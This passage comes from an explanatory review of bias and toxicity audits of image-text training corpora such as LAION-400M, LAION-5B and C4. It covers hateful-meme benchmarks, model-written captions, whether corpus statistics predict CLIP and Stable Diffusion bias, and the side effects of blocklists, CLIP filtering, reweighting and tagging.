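In June 2026, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues published a study of LAION-5B that looked for faces instead of whole bodies. They discarded faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which left 79,902. Two public tools, FairFace and DeepFace, estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a third labelled the facial expression.

FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. With this many faces, sampling error should be only about half a percentage point, so the choice of tool affected the result roughly twenty times as much. In LAION-400M, about 55% of the people whom Girrbach and colleagues labelled as either male or female were labelled male. All the estimates show more men than women, so the imbalance is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

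The study covers age, which the LAION-400M audit doesn't. According to FairFace, women are overrepresented among people under 30 and men among people over 30. According to DeepFace, the shift from women to men happens at 40. This pattern would be hard to find by searching for identity terms, because an image can show a middle-aged man without the caption giving his age.

To measure links between gender and expression, the team used a statistic called Ducher's Z. It is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they overlap as much as they possibly can. For a positive link between a large group and a rarer expression, it simplifies to

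Z = (group's share of faces with the expression − group's share of all faces) ÷ (1 − group's share of all faces)

The association between men and anger scored 0.42, which means that if 60% of all faces are male, about 77% of angry faces are. The association between women and happiness scored 0.19. However, the expression tool agrees with human labels only 66% of the time on its standard test, and it may label a stern man angry more readily than a stern woman. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues accept that their tools may add biases, and say that human labels would be needed to separate these from biases in the data.

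The study didn't examine captions, so it shows who is in the corpus and how they look, but not how the text describes them. The team released the image URLs with the labels, so an auditor could match the URLs to the alt-text and score it. But at the Hate Content Rate of 0.344% that Birhane and colleagues found for LAION-2B-en, the 37,331 English-language faces would have only about 130 hateful captions, too few to compare most groups.

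### When the picture changes the meaning

Labels for people don't help with the skunk example, because neither the words nor the animal is harmful on its own. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of content moderation, notes that the harm in hateful memes often comes from the interaction of text and image, so a model has to process both together.

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built the Hateful Memes benchmark to test this ability. Annotators rebuilt memes from public social media groups using licensed stock photos, then judged whether each one attacked people for a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. For each hateful meme they looked for a "benign confounder", the smallest change to the picture or the words that would make it harmless. In the mild example, the change could be replacing the skunk with roses, or changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell".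 A model that relies on a single word or object will get one of these versions wrong.

Half of the test memes are hateful, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In 2020, a text-only model reached 62.8%, the best model using both image and text 69.5%, and trained annotators 84.7%. When either the image or the text of a meme was hateful by itself, it was almost always the text, which is somewhat reassuring for caption audits. That may not hold for a scraped corpus, because the team had already removed nudity and other violating content, as well as memes with slurs.

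Specialised classifiers have since become almost as accurate as the annotators. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model first on explanations of each meme that drew on Wikipedia, then on yes-or-no labels, and finally on the borderline cases. This raised the model's accuracy from 63.4% to 83.5%. The paper lists 80.8% for a rival method from 2025.

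| Test | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | Text-only model, 2020 | 62.8% |
| Hateful Memes | Best joint model, 2020 | 69.5% |
| Hateful Memes | Specialised model, 2025 | 80.8% |
| Hateful Memes | Model by Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 83.5% |
| Hateful Memes | Trained annotators | 84.7% |
| FBHM | GPT-5-mini, 2026 | 58.4% |
| HarMeme | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 78.8% |

Success on Hateful Memes may not carry over to other material. *FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 newly made memes in ten versions each, which differ only in the group the meme is about. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 74% on Hateful Memes and 58% on the new set. Two thirds of the new test memes are hateful, so a program that always answered "hateful" would have scored 67%. Models often flagged harmless memes, including ones that opposed hate, when a group's name appeared near hostile words. Text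 classifiers make the same mistake, so giving a model the image as well doesn't remove it.

Bhaskar and colleagues then used 500 examples to adjust the internal activations of an open model, which raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The examples covered the same 25 kinds of meme as the test, so the gain may not extend to other kinds.

General-purpose models can detect harmful memes fairly well without special training, but not reliably. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four leading models from spring 2026 on 354 memes from the HarMeme dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 78.8%, while Kimi K2.6 was barely better than chance at separating harmful memes from harmless ones.

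### Using joint classifiers on a corpus

None of these tests used pairs from a training corpus. In 2023, Díaz and colleagues cited hateful meme detection as an example of an analysis that wasn't yet technically feasible for their kind of audit. No published audit appears to have searched a web-scale corpus yet for harm that arises from text and picture together. The closest is the screening of LLaVA's pretraining data, which checked images and captions separately.

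As in a caption audit, false positives could far outnumber correct flags. Suppose that 0.1% of pairs are hateful only when the image and text are read together, and that a classifier correctly classifies 83.5% of both hateful and harmless pairs. In a million pairs, it would find 835 of the 1,000 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 165,000 others, so about one flag in 200 would be correct. The real proportion would probably be higher, because the harmless memes in the benchmark are deliberately confusing and most pairs in a corpus aren't, but nobody has measured it.

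Memes also carry words inside the picture, which an audit of the alt-text alone would miss. For example, LAION-400M could contain a hateful meme with the alt-text "funny meme 12". To catch it, the auditor would have to extract the words from the image, then judge them together with the picture and the alt-text.

Small models could check images at a fairly low cost. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that one question about one small image takes 756 tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, 100 million pairs would cost about $7,600, compared with $3,000 for a language model that scores only captions. Larger models would cost more, and *Small Cues, Big Consequences* warns that they use many tokens even on a few hundred memes.

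Lighter classifiers aren't yet good enough. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) added 350,000 trainable parameters to CLIP and raised its AUC on Hateful Memes from 0.49 to 0.66. Kiela and colleagues (2020) got 0.69 with a text-only model, although the two results may come from different parts of the dataset.

A sample would be more practical than a full scan. An auditor could take 100,000 pairs that show people and score each caption twice, once with its own picture and once with a neutral one. If the score is much higher with the original picture, the picture may be changing the caption's meaning, and a person can read the pair and decide. This applies the idea of the benign confounder to a corpus and would give a first estimate of how common such pairs are.

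### Captions that a model writes

When a corpus builder replaces alt-text with model-written captions, a caption audit measures the model's descriptions instead of the original text. For the sleeping commuter, a model might write "A woman in a headscarf sleeps on a train". A search for "woman" would then find her, but the insult would be gone. For the skunk, the new caption would describe a skunk.

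Recaptioning leaves the images unchanged. A polite description of a demeaning image will get a low toxicity score, so the corpus will look cleaner than it is. A lower toxic share after recaptioning, like the one *From Pixels to Prose* reports, is therefore a finding about the text alone.

Girrbach and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happens to associations with identity. They instructed the model InternVL3-8B to describe each of the 200 million people objectively and without emotional language. Depending on the group, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the descriptions contained one of the 63 crime words. The rate was still nearly three times as high for men as for women, and twice as high for Middle Eastern people as for White people.

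The lifts in the original alt-text give a ratio of about 3.9 between Middle Eastern and White people (3.06 ÷ 0.78). The comparison with the new captions is rough, because the alt-text figure counts images and the new one counts people, but it suggests that rewriting weakened the association without removing it. The remaining association could come from the captioning model or from the pictures, which the team say often show armed conflict when they show Middle Eastern people. The team conclude from the low overall rates that the model's effect is small, but low overall rates don't explain why crime words are twice as common for one group as for another.

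In a model-written caption, "woman" is a label based on how the person looks, with the same weaknesses as a classifier's label. In alt-text, the word is usually chosen by a writer who may know the person. Model-written captions also use gender terms unevenly, and some of the published examples say "a woman" or "a man" while others say only "a person". The toxic share for "woman" therefore depends partly on when the captioning model uses the word.

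Names may also disappear from the new captions. To choose a captioning model, the team told GPT-5.1 to compare captions and penalise names and occupations that the picture didn't confirm. This makes sense for accuracy, but without names an auditor couldn't look people up in Wikidata, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did for web pages. Corpus builders can avoid most of these problems by publishing the original alt-text beside each new caption, so that auditors can score both.

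Girrbach and colleagues used their detailed descriptions for another kind of audit. They converted the descriptions into embeddings and trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break embeddings into recurring features. They then used these features to estimate the PMI between 2,392 topics and 14 combinations of gender and race. "Firearms & weapons" ranked near the top for Middle Eastern men, and "assault" for Black men. Neither link requires abusive text, so a toxicity audit could miss both.

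Some of the links are mistakes, though. "Java (programming language)" ranked high for Southeast Asian people, which the team traced to the Indonesian island. Their summary for Black women lists gymnastics as a theme, based on topics such as "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)", and "curling" ranked even higher. These topics seem more likely to come from hoop earrings, finger rings and curly hair than from sport.

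## What the counts predict about models, and what filtering on them does

A count of toxic captions matters most if models learn the associations it reveals, or if developers can use it to build a better corpus. Researchers have tested how well a corpus predicts a model's behaviour, but for gender rather than toxicity. For years, developers have deleted training data that a word list or classifier flagged, and the deletions have often harmed some groups more than others.

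### Whether models reproduce associations in the captions

Girrbach and colleagues labelled the perceived gender of people in LAION-400M partly to test whether the corpus predicts bias in trained models. They took two lists of words that describe people, mostly roles and occupations such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept the words that appear in the corpus at least 100 times. This left 2,261 words from the main list and 356 from the other.

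For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept those whose images show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. To measure bias in CLIP, they compared the word's embedding with the embeddings of pictures of women and men:

bias = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of all the similarities

A positive value means CLIP places the word closer to women. For Stable Diffusion, the measure is the share of images showing a woman, out of 100 generated per word with prompts such as "A picture of a sailor".

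They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the share of women in the corpus. For CLIP, the line explained 71% of the variation between words (R² = 0.71) with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with pictures from two other collections. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 64% and 63%. Twelve CLIP models gave similar results.

These relationships are strong, but at an R² of 0.64, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is still 60% of that of the bias values, because √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. The corpus therefore predicts the general pattern well, but it is much less reliable for predicting the bias of any single word.

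The experiment also doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on private data. If that data also showed few female sailors, the encoder could have introduced some of the bias. To establish the cause, someone would have to change the corpus and retrain the model.

The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. Toxicity would be even harder to study, because toxic captions are rare. A hundred captions are enough for a rough estimate of how many sailors are women, but if 0.3% of captions are toxic, a hundred would usually include none. Nobody appears to have tested whether the toxic share for an identity term predicts how a model treats that group.

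The closest attempt used only text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* describes a test that put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model originally trained on C4. Each question mentioned people of two ethnicities and asked, for example, which was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab", and the words near "Jewish" in C4 were also more positive than those near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues say they haven't shown a causal link. A match for two of the 15 ethnicities they tested is also weak evidence for a general rule.

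### When a model seems to exaggerate its data

A high R² doesn't show how strong a model's bias is. An image generator that doubled every gender gap in its training data would have the same R² as one that copied the gaps exactly.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the size of the gaps for 62 occupations. If *T* is the percentage of women in the training images for an occupation and *G* is the percentage in the generated images, then

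amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

In one illustration, 25% of the training images for "engineer" show women, but only 10% of the generated images do. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points away from an even split, so the amplification is 15 percentage points.

Stable Diffusion at first appeared to amplify bias by 12.57 points on average, but this result came from comparing training captions, about 60% of which stated the person's gender, with test prompts that never did. Writers also tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. The captions did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Counting all the captions therefore included many women explicitly described as women, while the prompts specified only "a mechanic".

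The team repeated the comparison with captions that resembled the prompts more closely:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| All captions, also used as the prompts | 0.68 |

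The last figure is low partly because the model nearly always follows a caption that states a gender. With only captions that didn't state one, amplification was 2.05 points. Few users type prompts that look like alt-text, so the 4.35 average is probably a better guide to ordinary use. But amplification varied widely between prompts. It was 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" them, so the model may really exaggerate bias for some prompts.

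Someone auditing for toxicity could make the same mistake. Suppose many captions with "deaf" are slogans from joke T-shirts, and a tester prompts an image generator with "a portrait of a deaf person". If the result is respectful, the tester might conclude that the toxic captions had no effect, when the prompt resembled a different set of captions. A fair test would compare the portrait with captions for portraits, and use slogan-like prompts to check whether the slogans influenced the model.

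### Larger corpora and racial labels

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models trained on LAION-400M with models trained on LAION-2B-en, which has the higher Hate Content Rate. The test images were 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone has a neutral expression and wears the same grey T-shirt. Each model matched every photograph with one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

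The table shows the share of men whom each model labelled "criminal", first after training on LAION-400M and then after training on LAION-2B-en.

| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

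The paper emphasises ViT-L-14, the largest model, in which the label became far more common for Black and Latino men. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* had earlier reported a similar rise, in which the average "criminal" score for Black men rose from 0.22 to 0.65. But in both smaller models, the label became less common for every group of men. All three models were trained on the same two corpora, so the higher rate of hateful captions can't by itself explain why the results moved in opposite directions. The team audited 14 models, but only these three designs were available for both corpora.

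The rise in "criminal" labels in ViT-L-14 was also largely a shift from another insulting label, "suspicious person", which fell by 65 percentage points for Black men and 75 for Latino men. For white women, however, both insulting labels rose, while "human being" fell by 56 points.

Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels, prompt wording or models could easily reverse their results, and that training settings such as batch size probably mattered. But they say they made the most standard choices available and still found serious harm. Their results are a good reason to test a model before using it, but weak evidence that larger corpora make models more racist.

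The ranking of the groups is more consistent than the effect of size. In all six cases, Black men received the "criminal" label more often than other men, and Black women more often than other women. Among men, the order was Black, Latino, White and Asian in five of the six. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar order for crime words in LAION-400M's captions. This suggests that the captions had some influence, although four groups can fall into the same order by chance.

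### Using an audit's scores as a filter

Developers can easily use an auditor's scores to delete toxic captions, but the deletions will repeat the classifier's errors. For the invented terms A and B, whose captions are equally toxic, deleting every flagged caption would remove 0.34% of the captions for A and 1.24% for B.

Removing about 1% of a group's captions may not affect a model much. But a stricter threshold could remove many more, and the harmless captions it removes may all be about one subject, such as gay weddings.

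Deletion also makes the classifier useless for checking the result. If the auditor scored the remaining captions with the same tool and threshold, the measured toxic share would be zero for both terms, even though the fifth of toxic captions that the classifier missed would remain. An auditor needs human labels, or at least a different classifier, to measure how much toxic text a filter missed.

### What blocklists removed

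The best-known case is C4, whose blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million by removing every page with a listed word. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual topics, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Some of the non-sexual pages may still have been abusive, but many were probably ordinary pages with one listed word.

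The list also removed pages in some dialects far more often than pages in others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* estimates that the list deleted 42% of pages in African-American English and 32% of pages in the English typical of Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of pages in the English typical of white Americans. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets, so it may have classified some pages by their swearing rather than their dialect, which would exaggerate the gap.

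After the blocklist was applied, African-American English made up 0.07% of C4. The removal rates imply that its share was only about 0.11% beforehand, so the blocklist worsened an existing shortage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all. The case against them is somewhat weaker for captions, because one listed word removes a caption and its picture rather than a whole page.

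In their tests on web pages that name people, Stranisci and Hardmeier also compared C4's blocklist (the Shutterstock list) with two quality filters:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

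The blocklist removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but it removed so little overall that women's share of mentions fell only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Any harm would come mainly from which mentions it removed. Across all the study's word lists and toxicity classifiers, the most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. Some of the difference between men and women therefore came from pornography, which the blocklist was meant to catch.

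Quality filters keep pages that resemble a trusted source, and the two in the table removed far more text. They removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, which raised women's share of the mentions. But they were poor at removing toxic text. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other filters had flagged as toxic, so the flagged share of sentences rose by about a quarter.

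Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on web sentences that mention gender or a region of origin. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a similar gap. The refined Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender mentions, at 3.5% against 5.7%.

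These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filters flagged those sentences, not what share of all text about transgender people a filter would delete. Filters could flag text about trans and cisgender people equally often overall, even if sentences about trans people were more likely to contain a sexual word and sentences about cisgender people were more likely to contain a slur.

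Better evidence comes from two linguistics students, who read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. One of these described a film or book character, an African-American drag queen apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The exact figure may not hold more widely, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, and agreement between the students was only moderate (kappa 0.46). But the filters would have to be much more accurate on other sentences for most of their deletions to be justified.

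### What CLIP filtering removed

CLIP filtering removes far more data from most image-text corpora than toxicity filters do. In CommonPool, where the CLIP filter kept 30% of pairs, Hong and colleagues compared the pass rates of pairs relating to different groups.

To study gender and age, the researchers ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 100,000 images and analysed about 11,000 that showed a single face. The unfiltered images contained 42.1% more male than female faces, and the filtered images 63.9% more. Filtering therefore reduced women's share of the faces from about 41% to 38%. A second labelling method also found that women passed the filter less often, by 25% to 28%, so the evidence that filtering lowers women's share is fairly convincing.

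Girls and young women passed the filter more often than boys and young men, but above the age of 20, men passed more often than women. In this sample, filtering would leave fewer examples of older women to train a model on, though they were already scarce. Hong and colleagues call it exclusion amplification when a filter removes proportionally more of a group that the data already under-represents.

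A caption's chance of passing the filter also depended on its other words. Among captions containing "queen", "girl" or "Asian", those that mention women were more likely to pass than those that mention men, while the reverse was true for "technology" and "career". These differences probably arose because CLIP had learned the same stereotypes and gave higher scores to image-caption pairs that fit them.

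Hong and colleagues add that other causes are possible. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites that write careful alt-text, which would score well whoever was in the picture. Whatever the reason, the data left after filtering has a different mix of people from the original data.

### Reweighting what remains

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) explains how the company removed violent and sexual images from an image generator's training set. The company counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It also describes a way to compensate for the filters' effect without restoring the deleted data.

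OpenAI also trained two generators with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation for CLIP, because only the data differed. Word counts may reveal little about such changes. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common, the filters would have lowered the share of "woman" among the two words only from 50% to about 48%, which seems too small to explain the change for "a ceo". The filters may have removed many more women from some kinds of picture than others, or OpenAI may have chosen an unusually striking prompt.

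OpenAI then gave greater weight to images like those that the filters had removed. It trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Training then treats the image as if it appeared four times. OpenAI used a simple classifier so that it would recognise broad kinds of image instead of just learning the filter's exact rule.

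After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown bias. The changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%. But the method undoes only the bias that the filter added, so the prompt "a ceo" would still produce more men than women.

Reweighting can't restore the variety that a filter removes either. If a filter deletes most pictures of women on beaches, heavier weights mean the model trains more often on the few that remain. The same OpenAI post reports that the images its earlier models reproduced exactly all had many near-duplicates in the training data, so very large weights could encourage copying.

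OpenAI later loosened its filters. The ones for DALL·E 2 had removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke none of OpenAI's rules. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, looser filters for DALL·E 3 enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. OpenAI could loosen the filters partly because it had added other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse some requests.

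A developer could give more weight to the harmless captions that contain an identity term, without deleting the toxic ones. This would lower the term's toxic share, as adding harmless captions would, but nobody appears to have tested whether it would weaken the model's association between the term and toxic text.

### Tagging toxic text

Tagging keeps the text and records its score, so developers can decide later what to do with it. LAION did this for images with its NSFW score. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta's developers likewise detected toxic text in Llama 3's training data without removing it, and used the information at a later stage.

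Developers can also put the tag in the training text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods, MEDA and INST, that label each training sentence with its toxicity. A model can then learn the difference between toxic and harmless text, and a user can ask for the harmless kind.

Tagging toxic captions instead of deleting them could work, but classifier errors would still cause problems. If a classifier wrongly tags many harmless captions about gay people as toxic, the model may learn to associate gay people with toxic text. A request for harmless images might then produce fewer gay couples. However, a developer can reverse bad tags, unlike deletions, by scoring the captions again and retraining.

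### Whether deleting toxic text improves a model

The best recent evidence for deleting toxic text comes from small language models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports experiments on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences before training significantly reduced the model's bias and slightly lowered its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but didn't reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus can't explain all of the reduction in bias.

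That comparison makes the result much stronger, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. Toxic sentences probably name social groups more often than random sentences do, so deleting them may have reduced bias partly by removing mentions of those groups rather than by removing abuse. A better control would delete harmless sentences that name the same groups as often as the toxic ones do.

The experiment also tested having a larger language model rephrase the toxic sentences politely. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* suggests that bias may have persisted because the larger model added its own. Model-written captions could have the same problem, so their lower toxicity scores don't guarantee that a model trained on them will be less biased.

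Li and colleagues argue the opposite, that some toxic text is useful. They trained billion-parameter language models on C4, adding text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. Models trained with more 4chan text produced more toxic output, as expected. But they were also better at recognising toxicity, and the researchers could locate toxicity more accurately in the models' internal activations.

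This made the toxicity easier to suppress. The researchers used steering, which shifted the activations away from the toxic direction as the model generated text. With steering, the models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the one trained on none, although too much 4chan text reversed the benefit. This approach also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than MEDA and INST did.

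One explanation is that a model trained on little abusive text doesn't represent abuse separately from other ideas, so suppressing it disturbs those ideas too. But simple classifiers applied to the model's activations identified toxic text only about one percentage point more accurately after 4chan training. The models trained on 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion, which may account for some of the gain.

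The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that toxic training text makes an unmodified model more biased or more likely to produce toxic output. Li and colleagues argue for keeping some of it only because developers can correct the model afterwards. Whether to delete toxic text therefore depends on how people will use the model. A company that runs a chatbot can steer every answer. The case for deleting clearly abusive captions is stronger for a CLIP model, because anyone can download it and use its embeddings directly to search or sort pictures.

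Neither study used images, and neither shows how filtering affects associations between a particular group and abuse. Toxic captions are also rarer than the toxic sentences in these experiments. Pysentimiento classifies about 0.3% of LAION-400M captions as toxic, so deleting them might bring less benefit and less harm.

A direct test would be to train several CLIP models on different versions of the same LAION-400M sample. One version would keep all the captions, one would omit the toxic ones, and one would omit an equal number of harmless captions that name the same groups. Other versions could be reweighted or tagged. A sample of 40 million pairs should contain roughly 120,000 captions that pysentimiento classifies as hateful, though very few for each rare identity term. CommonPool would be a poor choice because its makers already removed the captions that Detoxify flagged.
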